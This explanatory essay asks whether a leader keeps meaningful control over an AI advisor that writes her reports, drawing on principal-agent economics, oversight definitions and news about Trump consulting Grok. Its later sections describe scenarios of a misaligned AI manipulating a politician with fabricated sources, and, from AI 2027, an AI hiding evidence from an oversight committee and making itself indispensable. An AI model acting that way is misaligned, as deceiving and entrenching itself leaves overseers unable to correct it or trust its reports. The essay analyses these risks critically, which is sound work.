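# Can a leader control an AI advisor that supplies the leader's information?

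## The leader, the advisor and the plan

An AI advisor is an AI system that gathers information, builds plans and reports to a person who has the right to decide. Governments already put questions to such systems. As the systems do more of the planning, the leader may know about a matter only through the reports of the system that prepared it, a problem rulers have long had with their ministers and general staffs. If nobody else has a detailed picture of the plan, it is unclear how much control the leader keeps by being able to approve or reject it. This is a question of AI governance, but many of the tools for thinking about it come from economics and political science, which have long studied delegation to experts.

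### A plan with 1,000 assumptions

Suppose a head of government must approve a plan to rebuild her country's electricity grid, and an AI advisor has drawn it up. The advisor derived the plan from a plan model, meaning the full set of data, assumptions and calculations behind it. The model contains 1,000 assumptions, including the price of copper, demand in the tenth winter and the time a foreign factory needs to deliver a large transformer. The leader sees two pages and a recommendation. She has what economists call formal authority, the recognised right to make the decision. It is unclear whether she also has real authority, meaning actual influence over what gets decided.

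Two pages of print hold about 90 lines. If the advisor gave each of the model's thousand assumptions one line and left out everything else, including the recommendation, fewer than a tenth of them would fit. Even an honest two-page summary therefore omits nearly all of the model. Giving the leader the whole model would not help much. At five minutes per assumption, she would need 83 hours, or about two working weeks, and she would still have checked each assumption only in isolation, not how it interacts with the others across 499,500 possible pairs.

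Most of these omissions are probably harmless, because most assumptions could be somewhat wrong without changing the choice, but a few could change it. Suppose the advisor compared two designs, a single high-voltage backbone and a set of regional grids. The regional design costs 46 billion. The backbone costs 40 billion if its transformers arrive within two years, but 52 billion if they take four, because the country would then have more winters of power cuts. If the probability of late delivery is *p*, the backbone's expected cost is 40(1 − *p*) + 52*p*, which equals 46 when *p* is one half. In the plan model *p* is 0.3, so the backbone's expected cost is 43.6 billion and the advisor recommends it. If *p* had been 0.6, the expected cost would have been 47.2 billion and the advisor would have recommended the regional grids. The recommendation therefore depends on one number out of a thousand,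 which may not appear in the two pages.

The leader lacks three kinds of knowledge, which are easy to confuse. First, she does not know the state of the world, in this case when the transformers will arrive. The advisor does not know this either, though it may have the better estimate. Second, she does not know the contents of the plan, including the figure of 0.3 and the fact that the recommendation depends on it. Unlike the delivery date, these contents are already settled and recorded in a file. Third, she does not know the advisor's aims or how reliable it is. "Aims" here means whatever objective the advisor's output serves, and does not imply that a machine has desires. For example, she does not know whether the total counts a power cut in a poor district as heavily as she would, whether 0.3 rests on a careful reading of shipping records, or whether the system's earlier estimates of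 this sort have held up.

A leader can understand one of these points without understanding the others. A former engineer might know the transformer market well but not know that this plan depends on it. A leader who spent the 83 hours would know what the model contained, but might still be unable to tell a well-grounded number from a guess.

Results are slow to settle this. Suppose the leader approves the backbone and the transformers come late. The delay is only weak evidence about the advisor, since an event with a true probability of 0.3 happens three times in ten. If the leader had thought it equally likely that the true probability of delay was 0.3 or 0.6, the delay should raise her confidence in 0.6 from one half to two thirds. That is a real change but far from proof, and a country does not rebuild its grid often enough to provide many more data points.

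### Principal and agent

Economists describe arrangements like this one as a relation between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out for the principal. Here the leader is the principal and the advisor is the agent. There is an information asymmetry between them, which means that one knows things relevant to the decision that the other does not. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) extends this framework from employers and employees to people and AI systems, and describes the forms that information asymmetry takes in economics.

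Hidden action means that the principal cannot observe whether the agent's conduct serves her. For example, the leader cannot see whether the advisor tested the backbone against the worst storm on record or a mild one. Hidden information means that she cannot fully assess the agent's abilities before she engages it, so she may appoint a system that forecasts demand well but construction times badly. Non-verifiability means that she cannot prove to outsiders what she has observed. She may see that a careless assumption ruined the plan but have no evidence that would establish this to a court or regulator.

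According to LaCroix, all of this can matter even when the advisor shares the leader's aims. In the economic theory, conflicting aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem, and the grid plan illustrates why.

A leader can make a bad decision even when her advisor's objective matches hers exactly and neither deceives the other. Suppose the advisor uses ten years of shipping records to estimate a 0.3 chance that the transformers will arrive late. Last week the transport minister told the leader that the country's only deep-water port will close for repairs. She does not know that the plan depends on the port, so she does not mention the closure. The advisor has no record of it and leaves the estimate unchanged. She approves the backbone when she should have refused it. The asymmetry runs in both directions, because seeing the mistake requires both her knowledge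 of the closure and the advisor's model, which shows why the closure matters.

Now let the aims differ and the information be complete. The advisor's objective leaves out power cuts in villages of fewer than 500 people, because the officials who set it up used a national statistic that starts at 500. This time the leader knows every assumption and every weight, and understands them. She notices the gap, puts the villages back into the total and chooses again. The conflict of aims has cost her an afternoon. In the economists' idealised model she can go further and design a contract under which the agent does best for itself by serving her, even though its goals are different. (What would take the place of pay or dismissal in such a contract with an AI system is much less obvious.)

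This remedy requires complete information, but the leader in the original example has only two pages, so the missing villages stay missing. She would have corrected the error in a minute had she seen it. A fairly small difference in aims does damage here because she lacks the information to notice it. LaCroix treats aims and information as separate axes for this reason. Improving one does not guarantee any improvement in the other, but problems with one can worsen problems with the other. His example is predictive policing, where biased arrest data distort what the system optimises and also hide the distortion from the people it affects.

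LaCroix sees an important difference between human agents, who have interests of their own, and AI systems, which have only the objective that people programmed into them. On this view, conflict with an AI system arises because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. This may oversimplify the problem, because developers train current systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and training can produce behaviour that departs from the objective they had in mind. Either way, the leader cannot infer the advisor's aims from its recommendation.

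His framework has one more axis, which is who the principals are. The leader is rarely the only person with a claim on the advisor. A company built it, officials configured it, and its objective affects the people whose electricity goes out, though they had no part in setting it. A system can perform nearly perfectly and transparently for one of these parties and still fail another. For a head of government who uses a commercial product, the other party that matters most is the company.

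### Leaders and AI advisors in 2026

The case that brought this subject into American politics was a meeting in the Oval Office in December 2025 between President Donald Trump and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI. *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a TIME interview with Trump published on 1 October, disclosed that he spent hours there asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, about his presidency and legacy. The account comes from an official who was present, according to *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026). One question was how Venezuelans might react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was a deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026.

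Mediafax's *Trump a cerut ajutorul lui Grok înainte de operațiunea împotriva lui Maduro* pointed out that TIME's information does not show Grok recommending the capture; Trump asked about public reaction, not about whether to give an order. There is no evidence that the chatbot determined the operation, as The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* also stated. El Diario de Sonora's *Demócratas investigarán a Trump por usar la IA Grok de Elon Musk* (2026) overstated Grok's role by describing the December meeting as a planning session. The order may well have been the same without Grok. Washington was already putting heavy pressure on Maduro's government, and according to Mediafax the administration was preparing scenarios for the period after his possible removal.

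The episode does illustrate how a leader may come to trust an advisor. The Daily Beast's *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* quotes officials from TIME's report as saying that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious". Celebrations did follow the capture, but it was not difficult to forecast that many people would welcome the fall of an unpopular ruler. A leader can learn little from that success about how the same system would do on a harder question, such as what government would come next. The Daily Beast noted that Venezuelans had yet to get free and fair elections.

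On 28 October 2026 two senior Democrats in the House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin of the Judiciary Committee and Robert Garcia of the Oversight Committee, wrote to Trump about the report (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). They asked whether he had been taking advice from Grok in his official duties. They argued that when the president, his staff or his advisors use chatbots for official work, the prompts and answers are presidential records that belong to the United States and that the White House must preserve.

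The letter is a partisan document, written days before the midterm elections, but some of the concerns in it match the leader's difficulties over the grid. Raskin and Garcia questioned the technology's reliability, calling it "highly manipulable and demonstrably error-prone". They cited a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship; the report's author had relied on a chatbot. They also questioned the technology's aims, or at least who sets them, noting that Musk had Grok altered in 2025 to stop answers he considered politically correct, and that he has large business interests in China, a close ally of Maduro's government. They offered no evidence that either fact shaped the answer about Venezuela, but argued that an owner can change what a president's advisor outputs, and that the president might not know.

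They asked for much more than the transcripts. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, they also asked about contracts with AI vendors, whether those vendors can retain White House prompts or train models on them, classified information, and outside access to logs. They requested a closed-door briefing by 5 p.m. on 11 November. An unnamed White House official told Politico, as relayed by The Korea Times, that the administration preserves all records required by law. What the law requires may be open to argument. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the National Archives advises federal agencies to keep AI exchanges that officials rely on in making decisions, but leaves each agency to judge when using AI for personal convenience has become official business.

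It is unclear whether the briefing took place. Around the day of the deadline, KSL's *The Latest* reported a White House warning that the Democrats' planned investigations might amount to "blatant criminality". *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers have announced. Its entries for 23 November to 1 December do not mention the briefing, though they include a letter that Raskin and Garcia co-signed on another matter. Since the meeting was to be private, this omission is weak evidence either way. Democrats won both chambers in November and gain the power to subpoena on 3 January 2027, so the two men will soon be able to do more than ask.

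Even a complete set of transcripts, showing what the president asked and was told, would resolve only some of the questions the grid plan raises. The equivalent record in the grid case is the two pages and whatever the leader typed in reply, and the figure of 0.3 might not appear in either.

Bulgaria has tried a more official arrangement that gives AI much less power. BNT News' *Ivan Vasilev hired an advisor who never sleeps and never lobbies* reported that in June 2026 Ivan Vassilev, the minister of innovation and digital transformation, created an advisory council made up entirely of AI systems. Its first member is a humanoid robot named Robert, which he recruited on stage at a technology conference in Sofia. The ministry calls the council informal and gives it no authority to make decisions or replace anyone. Vassilev promised that people would keep full responsibility for decisions and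 that he would always set the direction himself.

That promise does not quite answer the worry about control, because the advisor in the grid example has no authority to decide either. Its influence comes from knowing things the leader does not. The ministry also presents the systems as free of political interests and institutional bias, but somebody would have to check that claim about their aims and reliability. The Bulgarian council is harmless for now because its job is to offer perspectives and pose questions, and because the ministry keeps its human experts and departments.

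Neither Grok in the Oval Office nor Robert in Sofia held the only model of a plan. Trump could have put his question about Venezuelan opinion to diplomats and intelligence agencies, and no account describes the chatbot as holding the plan for the raid. Pentagon officials have said, according to Mediafax, that a government version of Grok supported the deployment of forces and the selection of targets in the war with Iran. Those uses are closer to planning. "Supported" could mean anything from sorting lists to proposing the targets, but it does not suggest that the officers relied on Grok alone for their picture of the campaign.

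## What it means to keep meaningful control

### Rulers and the people who inform them

A leader who can approve or reject the grid plan has some control, but it may be slight, as political thinkers noticed long before computers. Max Weber, the German sociologist, wrote in the early twentieth century that a minister facing officials is like a dilettante facing experts, because the officials have specialised training, constant practice and knowledge of the files. In the chapter on bureaucracy from *Economy and Society*, reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, Weber also pointed out that laymen can judge an expert's qualifications only from experience, after the expert has served. He was writing about voters who elect officials, but a minister who inherits a department has the same problem.

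The chapter mentions one partial solution. Persia's telegraph officials had orders to bypass the local authorities and report everything that happened in the provinces to the Shah, and anyone could protest directly by telegraph. This gave the Shah an independent channel, a source of information that the advisor (here, the provincial authorities) could not shape. But it was independent only of those authorities, since the Shah now depended on the telegraph officials for news of the provinces.

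Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who had joined the Nazi party, made this dependence the subject of a dialogue in 1954. Grimaldi (2019), in *The Solitude of Power*, translates its central observation that even the most absolute prince must trust reports and depends on his counsellors. Schmitt called the people around the ruler the "antechamber of power". He thought the antechamber grows with the ruler's power, because a ruler who decides more relies more on others for information and meets fewer people outside their circle. If he is right, a leader who distrusts her energy ministry gains little by moving the grid plan into her own office, because she will then depend on whoever briefs that office.

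Schmitt's dialogue grew out of his interrogations at Nuremberg, and Grimaldi reads it partly as a defence, meant to convince the Americans that he had lacked access to power. Grimaldi still considers the description perceptive. But we can't tell from it how much power passes to the antechamber, which presumably depends on how much the ruler can find out for herself.

### How often the advisor decides

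Drawing on Weber, Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a leader and an advisor facing several possible projects that look identical until somebody investigates. When the leader investigates, she has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth; otherwise she learns nothing. The advisor has probability *e* of learning the same. If the leader knows the values, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the advisor recommends. If only the advisor has learned them, she accepts the recommendation, because the advisor's favourite is worth something to her on average and a blind choice could be a disaster. If neither has learned anything, no project goes ahead.

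The leader has the formal right to decide every case, but in practice the advisor decides whenever it is informed and the leader is not, which has probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose the leader has time to understand one plan in twenty (*E* = 0.05) and the advisor understands nineteen in twenty (*e* = 0.95). The advisor's choice then prevails with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, or about 90%. The leader's own choice prevails in 5% of cases, and in the remaining 4.75% neither knows enough to act.

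A leader who loses real authority to an advisor may still benefit from the advisor. Aghion and Tirole write *B* for the value to the leader of her favourite project and α for the average fraction of *B* she gets from the advisor's favourite. Leaving aside the effort of her investigations, she can expect *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*. With the numbers above, that is 0.86*B* if α = 0.9 and 0.32*B* if α = 0.3. Both are far better than the 0.05*B* she would get alone, so even a leader with a fairly poorly matched advisor has good reason to keep it.

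The leader also chooses how hard to check. In the model, a little more checking is worth (1 − α*e*)*B* to her, and she checks until the extra effort outweighs that benefit. If α is 0.9, the value of checking falls from 0.55*B* when the advisor is informed half the time to 0.145*B* when it is informed 95% of the time. So a sensible leader checks a capable and well-matched advisor much less than a mediocre one, which increases the advisor's real authority. This would be harmless if she knew α, but in the grid example she doesn't, and checking less deprives her of one of the few ways she could find out.

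A leader can also lose control because she is overloaded or rushed, however much or little she trusts the advisor. If she has too many matters to handle, she has less attention for each, and if she must decide quickly, she investigates only superficially. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only when the thesis arrives, when they can usually do little except accept it. A head of government who first hears of the grid plan when it needs her signature is in much the same position.

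The figure of 90% can overstate the advisor's power. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which one of the plausible projects would harm the leader. Even if she knows nothing, she can refuse to approve any project until the advisor gives her evidence that rules out the harmful one. This works only with what economists call hard information, which she can verify once she sees it. A signed delivery contract from the transformer factory would probably count, but a statement that the backbone is the safer choice would not.

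The model leaves out the possibility that matters most for AI advisors, which is that the leader is confident and wrong. In the model, she either knows everything or knows that she knows nothing, and what she learns comes from her own investigation. If she investigates the grid plan by questioning the advisor that wrote it, her *E* may seem to her much higher than 0.05 without her getting any better at catching mistakes. A main reason for her to hold back from checking in the model is that human subordinates put in less effort when she checks more, because she will overrule them more often. It is not clear that an AI advisor would do the same.

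### Definitions of control

The formula (1 − *E*)*e* measures whose choice prevails. It does not show whether the leader has lost control, because an advisor with α = 1 might prevail nine times in ten and recommend exactly what she would have chosen. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have tried to define control, mostly with other uses of AI in mind.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments wanted people to remain in control of lethal force but had not settled what that involved. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may have too little information or too few options, like an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions,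 tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds both to the facts of the situation and to the relevant people's moral reasons for acting, so it would behave differently if either were different. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate it with a tennis match. Viewers leave the room just before the end of a Wimbledon final. While they are out, rain stops play and the broadcaster switches to last year's final between the same players. The viewers come back, see Federer win, and turn off the television. Federer does go on to win this year's match, so their belief is true, and they had good reason to hold it. But they do not know that he won, because they would have believed it even if he had lost.

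A report to a leader can be correct in the same accidental way. If the two pages on the grid would have described delivery as likely to be on time whatever the shipping records showed, then the leader does not know that delivery is likely to be on time, even if it is. The leader's knowledge depends on whether the report would have changed if the facts had been different, which one accurate report cannot establish.

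Tracing means that people can always trace the outcome back to at least one person who helped design or operate the system. It extends the reasoning by which we hold a drunk driver responsible for a crash. He may have been unable to control the car at that moment, but he chose to drink knowing that he would drive.

Neither condition specifies which human must be in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system may be under meaningful human control while it tracks the reasons of its designers or of legislators, and not always those of its operator. They also accept that it may pursue bad goals. That is reasonable for a theory meant to prevent harms for which nobody is responsible, but it is too permissive for a leader who needs to control her advisor. If the grid plan follows the wishes of the company that built the advisor, it is under human control even though the leader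 doesn't control it.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person supervising a system is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She has causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She has epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about her situation, including the risk and what would reduce it. She has self-control, meaning that she can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which someone badly short of sleep may be unable to do. And she has fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. On their account, the first three conditions together are what it takes to be morally responsible, so an effective supervisor is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions.

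Several details of this account carry over to leaders. Causal power excludes what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or instructions that everyone ignores by default. An unattractive option is still real. The supervisor needs only enough knowledge for her purpose. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and calling a supervisor effective means that she is effective enough for the situation. Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much is enough, which is the difficult part for a leader with two pages. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the four conditions and adds advice on making the supervisor's work motivating, which is probably more useful for a control room than for a head of government.

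The most precise definitions come from Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*. They consider a single instruction, shutdown, in a model related to the off-switch game, which later work on advisors draws on. An AI system acts, a person decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the system then does or does not comply. The person's utility *U* measures how well things turn out for her, with zero as the neutral level. Carey and Everitt define three properties:

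- Obedience: if the person asks for shutdown, the system shuts down with probability one.
- Vigilance: the person asks for shutdown whenever, given the information she has, she should expect to be better off with the system shut down.
- Caution: shutting the system down leaves her with an expected utility of at least zero.

A system that obeys shutdown requests, ensures that the person is vigilant, and is cautious provably has an expected utility of at least zero for that person. Without caution, a system could obey every request and still escape shutdown by making itself indispensable, because stopping it would then do so much damage that even a vigilant person would not ask it to stop.

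Carey and Everitt also examine a simple test of control, which is whether the system would still serve the person if she changed her mind. Their example is a chatbot that first manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she requests. The two distortions cancel out, so the chatbot shuts down whenever she would be better off without it. But it would no longer serve her if she came to care simply about being obeyed, so she does not control it even though she gets the right outcome.

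However, a guarantee about averages can hold even when the leader approves every bad plan. Suppose an advisor's two pages read the same whether the plan behind them will gain the country 10 billion or lose it 10 billion, and that four plans in five are good. The average plan with such a report gains 6 billion, so a leader who approves every one of them is vigilant in the formal sense. The advisor obeys any refusal, and she loses nothing by refusing, so all three properties hold. Yet she cannot tell which plans are bad. If she could, she would refuse one in five, and the average gain would rise to 8 billion. Carey and Everitt note that more information allows a vigilant person to request shutdown less often, but their definition of vigilance does not require her to have more.

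Vigilance is also hard to verify in practice, because its definition includes the person's true utility. Carey and Everitt concede that a designer with access to that utility could build a system to maximise it, and would have much less need of the person's instructions. Their definitions are more useful for describing what a control arrangement would have to achieve than for checking whether one achieves it.

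### A three-part test

These accounts suggest that a leader has meaningful control over a decision if she can change it, would learn in time of facts that call for changing it, and would act on them. This test is a synthesis, and none of the accounts states it in this form.

Being able to change the decision corresponds to formal authority in Aghion and Tirole, causal power in Sterz and colleagues, and obedience in Carey and Everitt. But a leader may have this ability and be unable to use it in practice. If the old grid will fail next month and the advisor has let every other plan lapse, she can refuse to sign, but the consequences would be unacceptable.

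Learning in time corresponds to *E* and to epistemic access. The conditional "would" comes from tracking, which requires that the news reach her if the facts turn out badly, however reassuring things are today. "In time" matters because the news may arrive after the contracts are signed. Learning a fact must also include learning that it matters. The leader who heard about the port closure did not know that her plan depended on the port, so she had no reason to change the decision.

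The requirement that the leader would act covers self-control and fitting intentions. She may see that a plan is wrong and sign it anyway because she is exhausted or has already announced it. Sterz and colleagues also mention that a supervisor who has to file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if she thinks she could not explain the override well.

The test does not include tracing, because tracing concerns who is answerable for an outcome, and a leader could be answerable for a decision she had no chance to correct. Facts "call for" a change if understanding them would lead her to choose differently by her own standards. Those standards need not be good, so a leader who wants a bad grid for corrupt reasons may be in full control of getting one.

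The test does not rule out an advisor that leaves the facts alone but changes what the leader cares about, so that fewer facts would give her reason to make a change. Carey and Everitt admit that their own definition permits some such influence on a person's moods and preferences. The theory of responsibility that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on excludes it in principle, by requiring that the way a person decides be her own and not the product of manipulation or indoctrination. But manipulation is hard to tell from ordinary persuasion, and a leader whose advisor has changed her mind may be the person least able to tell which it used.

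Control under this test is a matter of degree. Suppose that ten facts could each reverse the choice of grid. If five of them would reach her in time and she would act on four of those, she would correct the decision in four cases out of ten. Improving her willingness to act could add only one more case, whereas better information could add several. (The count treats all ten facts as equally likely and equally serious, which they would not be.)

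Several familiar safeguards give the leader less than meaningful control. A veto lets the leader stop a plan, but it doesn't help them get a different one or know when to use the veto. An off switch will not stop the builders if they have already started on the backbone. Switching off the advisor may also be dangerous. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that runs an electricity network, where an orderly shutdown would require handing control back to people who can use it.

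Legal responsibility is also a separate matter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some kinds of liability require only a fairly simple causal connection, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their account of moral responsibility as a legal one. A legal duty to supervise an AI system may give someone a reason to look for errors, but it does not by itself enable her to find them. The leader of the country with the new grid may well have to resign over the power cuts, but her resignation would not show that she could have prevented them.

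She can pass the test without understanding every detail. She could know nothing about 990 of the thousand assumptions and keep control, provided that she hears about the ten that could reverse the choice. But somebody has to pick out those ten, and in the example the advisor does. Agreeing with the outcome is also not enough, because she could be delighted with the backbone and have had no more influence over it than the viewers had over the tennis.

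### Four hard cases

Counting how often leaders overrule their advisors is a poor way to measure control, because a leader in full control could still accept good advice every time. If 99% of the advice is good, a leader who would catch and refuse every bad recommendation still has a 37% chance of meeting none in a hundred (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Her record would then be identical to that of a leader who signs without reading. The two differ in how they would respond to a bad recommendation, so an observer would learn more from a leader's response to one deliberately flawed recommendation than from her responses to another hundred good ones.

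The next case is a leader who has a veto but no grounds for using it. She is ready to refuse plans and the advisor will comply, but nothing she sees distinguishes good plans from bad. If she vetoes one plan in ten at random, she will stop a tenth of the bad plans and a tenth of the good ones. She could also veto everything. Carey and Everitt note that a person who always requests shutdown is vigilant, and this kind of control is worth having where doing nothing is safe. But it only lets her decide whether anything happens, not what happens. She fails the test because she would not learn of the facts that call for a refusal. The way out, given in Aghion and Tirole's footnote, is to refuse until the advisor produces evidence she can verify. She can then use the veto to get information, but she has to know what to ask for.

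Whether being offered a single option takes control away from a leader depends on why there is only one. If the backbone is the only design that physics and the budget allow, she has little choice, but the advisor has not taken anything from her. If the regional design is feasible and the advisor left it out of the two pages, she could in principle still order it, but she does not know it exists. If the advisor knew about it and let the factory's last production slots go to another country, she has lost the power to choose it, and hearing about it now will not help. These situations look alike to her because in each she sees one plan to sign. Asking what else the advisor considered is a start, but she still depends on the advisor for the answer.

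In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight in which a drone crashes, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. These are reports of how people felt, and people can overestimate or underestimate their control. But they suggest that a leader who feels she has little to do with the outcome may also look less hard for options she wasn't given.

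The strongest reason to doubt that control requires so much is the case of a patient who trusts her surgeon. She cannot judge the surgeon's technique, and she is unconscious during the operation. Yet most people consider this kind of deference, which means accepting advice without judging its content, sensible. Under the test, she has no control over how the surgeon operates, but she can have control over whether to have the operation and who performs it. For that, she must be able to withdraw, and she must be in a position to hear, for example, that the hospital suspended the surgeon the night before.

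Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case from aviation. In a split-second emergency, a pilot's default is to defer to the collision-avoidance system. Before the flight, he has a duty to check that the aircraft will allow him to do what he ought to do, or to have somebody inspect it for him, and he must rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. Both the pilot and the surgeon's patient exercise control before they defer, and that control depends on people other than the surgeon or the system they trust. A surgeon has a licence, colleagues who would notice if too many patients died, and a record of similar operations. The patient can also ask another surgeon.

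A leader could reasonably defer to an AI advisor on the same terms, and on the price of copper she probably should. The terms are harder to meet for the whole grid plan, because there is no long record of similar plans and nobody else has a detailed model with which to give a second opinion. The patient and the surgeon also agree on what a successful operation would be, whereas the leader has to decide how much a power cut in a small village should count. And while a patient may choose to hand over control of her own treatment without asking questions, the villagers have not agreed to let the leader do that with their electricity.

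## The argument that the leader loses control

Several writers think that a leader who defers to an AI advisor over something as large as the whole grid plan will end up controlling very little. None of them puts the argument in exactly this form, but it goes roughly as follows:

1. To control a decision, the leader must be able to tell good advice from bad in time to act on the difference.
2. To tell them apart, she needs information or checks that the advisor does not shape.
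3. An advisor that has the only plan model and writes the reports shapes nearly all the information and checks she has.
4. Speed, rivalry and the advisor's own good record make independent checking too costly to keep up.

So the leader keeps her title and loses control.

The first premise restates the "learning in time" part of the test for meaningful control. The second premise looks too strong, because a report can be informative even if the advisor wrote every word of it. Suppose the leader thinks the grid plan is as likely to be bad as good, and that there is a 90% chance the advisor reports honestly and a 10% chance it praises every plan. A good plan is certain to get a favourable report, while a bad one has a 10% chance of getting one. A favourable report should therefore raise her confidence that the plan is good from 50% to about 91%.

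But she needs some basis for the 90%. If that figure rests on the advisor's own account of its reliability, a dishonest advisor would have given the same account. The independent information that premise 2 requires can therefore be about the advisor instead of the plan, which makes the requirement easier to meet but doesn't remove it. Premises 3 and 4 are claims about how governments would work in practice, and most of the disagreement is about them.

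### The politician and his aide

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a scenario that fits premise 3. An AI system is trying to convince a busy politician that his longtime aide is secretly undermining him, which is false. It tells him so directly. Over the next month, his chief of staff mentions that the aide has hardly been at work. A think tank report, fabricated by AI, says the aide's foreign policy advice has been consistently misguided, and constituent emails demand action on an issue the aide told the politician to ignore. Some of the emails are real and others are synthetic, and algorithms have amplified them all. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the system shows him the weakest counterarguments available.

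The politician in the story checks the claim, but all his checks run through the same AI, which is behind all six sources that corroborate the lie. If six independent sources each multiplied the odds that a claim was true by ten, together they would multiply the odds by a million. With one system behind all six, the odds should rise by a factor of only about ten. The aide might also have warned the politician about the system's other mistakes, so dismissing the aide would make the next lie harder to catch.

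The politician has a sensible reason to believe the system. He once dismissed its warnings about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs while his approval rating collapsed. He concluded that he should listen when it disagrees with him. But a good forecast about infrastructure is only weak evidence that the system is right about an aide's loyalty, and even weaker evidence that it would report honestly on someone who stood in its way.

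The post's author thinks that most of the things that lead people to believe a claim would favour the AI, including a source's past usefulness, colleagues' beliefs, repetition and self-interest. The hardest to exploit is the habit of checking claims, which the author expects most officials to lack. The author also doubts that people will come to believe the truth without help, since they often keep false beliefs even when others try to correct them, and here the AI would decide which corrections reach the politician.

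The story assumes that the AI is trying hard to convince people of particular falsehoods, that different AI systems collude, that nobody has taken precautions, and that the AI outperforms people at every job that can be done remotely. The author chose these pessimistic assumptions deliberately, and claims only that such a system could convince most people of something slightly crazy, such as the aide's treachery, but perhaps not that 1 + 1 = 3. The story is weak evidence about real governments, since every event in it is invented. But it does show that an advisor that supplies the answers could mislead a leader who asks sensible questions.

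### Speed, rivals and a good record

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), illustrates premise 4 most fully. In it, AI systems take over research at an imaginary American company, OpenBrain. By the spring of 2027, people need several days to check what the company's system Agent-3 does in one. OpenBrain uses an older system to help with the checking, which keeps the workload manageable but widens the gap in ability between the supervisor and the system it supervises. Staff are at first reluctant to defer to Agent-3 on strategy, but become less so as it builds up a good record on short-term decisions. It still tells people what they want to hear on questions where results are hard to judge.

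Checking is still useful when staff fall behind. Suppose each day's work takes three days to check, so the staff check a third of the days, chosen at random, and always find any distortion in the work they check. If the advisor distorts its work on ten different days, they have only about a 2% chance of missing all ten. If it does so once, they have a two-in-three chance of missing it. Partial checking will therefore probably catch an advisor that distorts its work habitually, but miss a single decisive distortion. The LessWrong post makes the related point that the AI needs to succeed only occasionally, while people may have to be vigilant all the time.

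In the scenario, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that the next system, Agent-4, is working against them. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. In one of the two endings, a committee of officials and executives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor that keeps alarming evidence from the committee. The successor becomes a trusted advisor to most senior officials, and losing it would be as disabling for them as losing a laptop and a best friend at once. Those who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do. It still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, so they have formal authority without real authority.

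In the other ending, two of the committee's votes go the other way. The company cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their memory, questions them separately, and catches them in contradictory lies. So Kokotajlo and colleagues do not treat the loss of control as inevitable. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AI of this kind, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The dates matter less here than how control is lost, with people no longer checking the AI because they are afraid of losing a race.

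A small example shows when that fear would be enough. Two rival states each decide whether to check their advisors' plans. A state that skips the checks loses an average of 3 to undetected errors. If only one state skips them, it also gains 5 by getting ahead, and the other loses 5. If the rival checks, a state gets 2 by skipping and 0 by checking. If the rival skips, it gets −3 by skipping and −5 by checking. Each state therefore does better by skipping, whatever its rival does, and both end up with −3 when they could have had 0 by checking. If the average loss from undetected errors were 6 instead, each would do better by checking, whatever its rival did.

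Premise 4 is therefore plausible where a short lead matters more than avoiding the errors that checking would catch, as many people believe is true of wars and of AI development. It is much less plausible for rebuilding an electricity grid, because a country that will spend ten years on the work can usually take a month to check the plan.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar pressure that arises even if no AI system schemes. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI systems take over these roles, that need weakens, and competition pushes firms and governments to hand over more of them. The paper is about humanity's influence as a whole, not a leader's control of her advisor. A ruler whose AI systems collected the revenue and kept order might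 control those systems completely while her citizens lost their power over her. But the paper's account of competition supports premise 4, and it applies even if nobody lies to the leader.

### Checking a plan and making one

Checking may take much less work than premise 4 suggests. It takes some work to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but only a few seconds to confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that verifying work is much easier than producing it in virtually every area of research and development.

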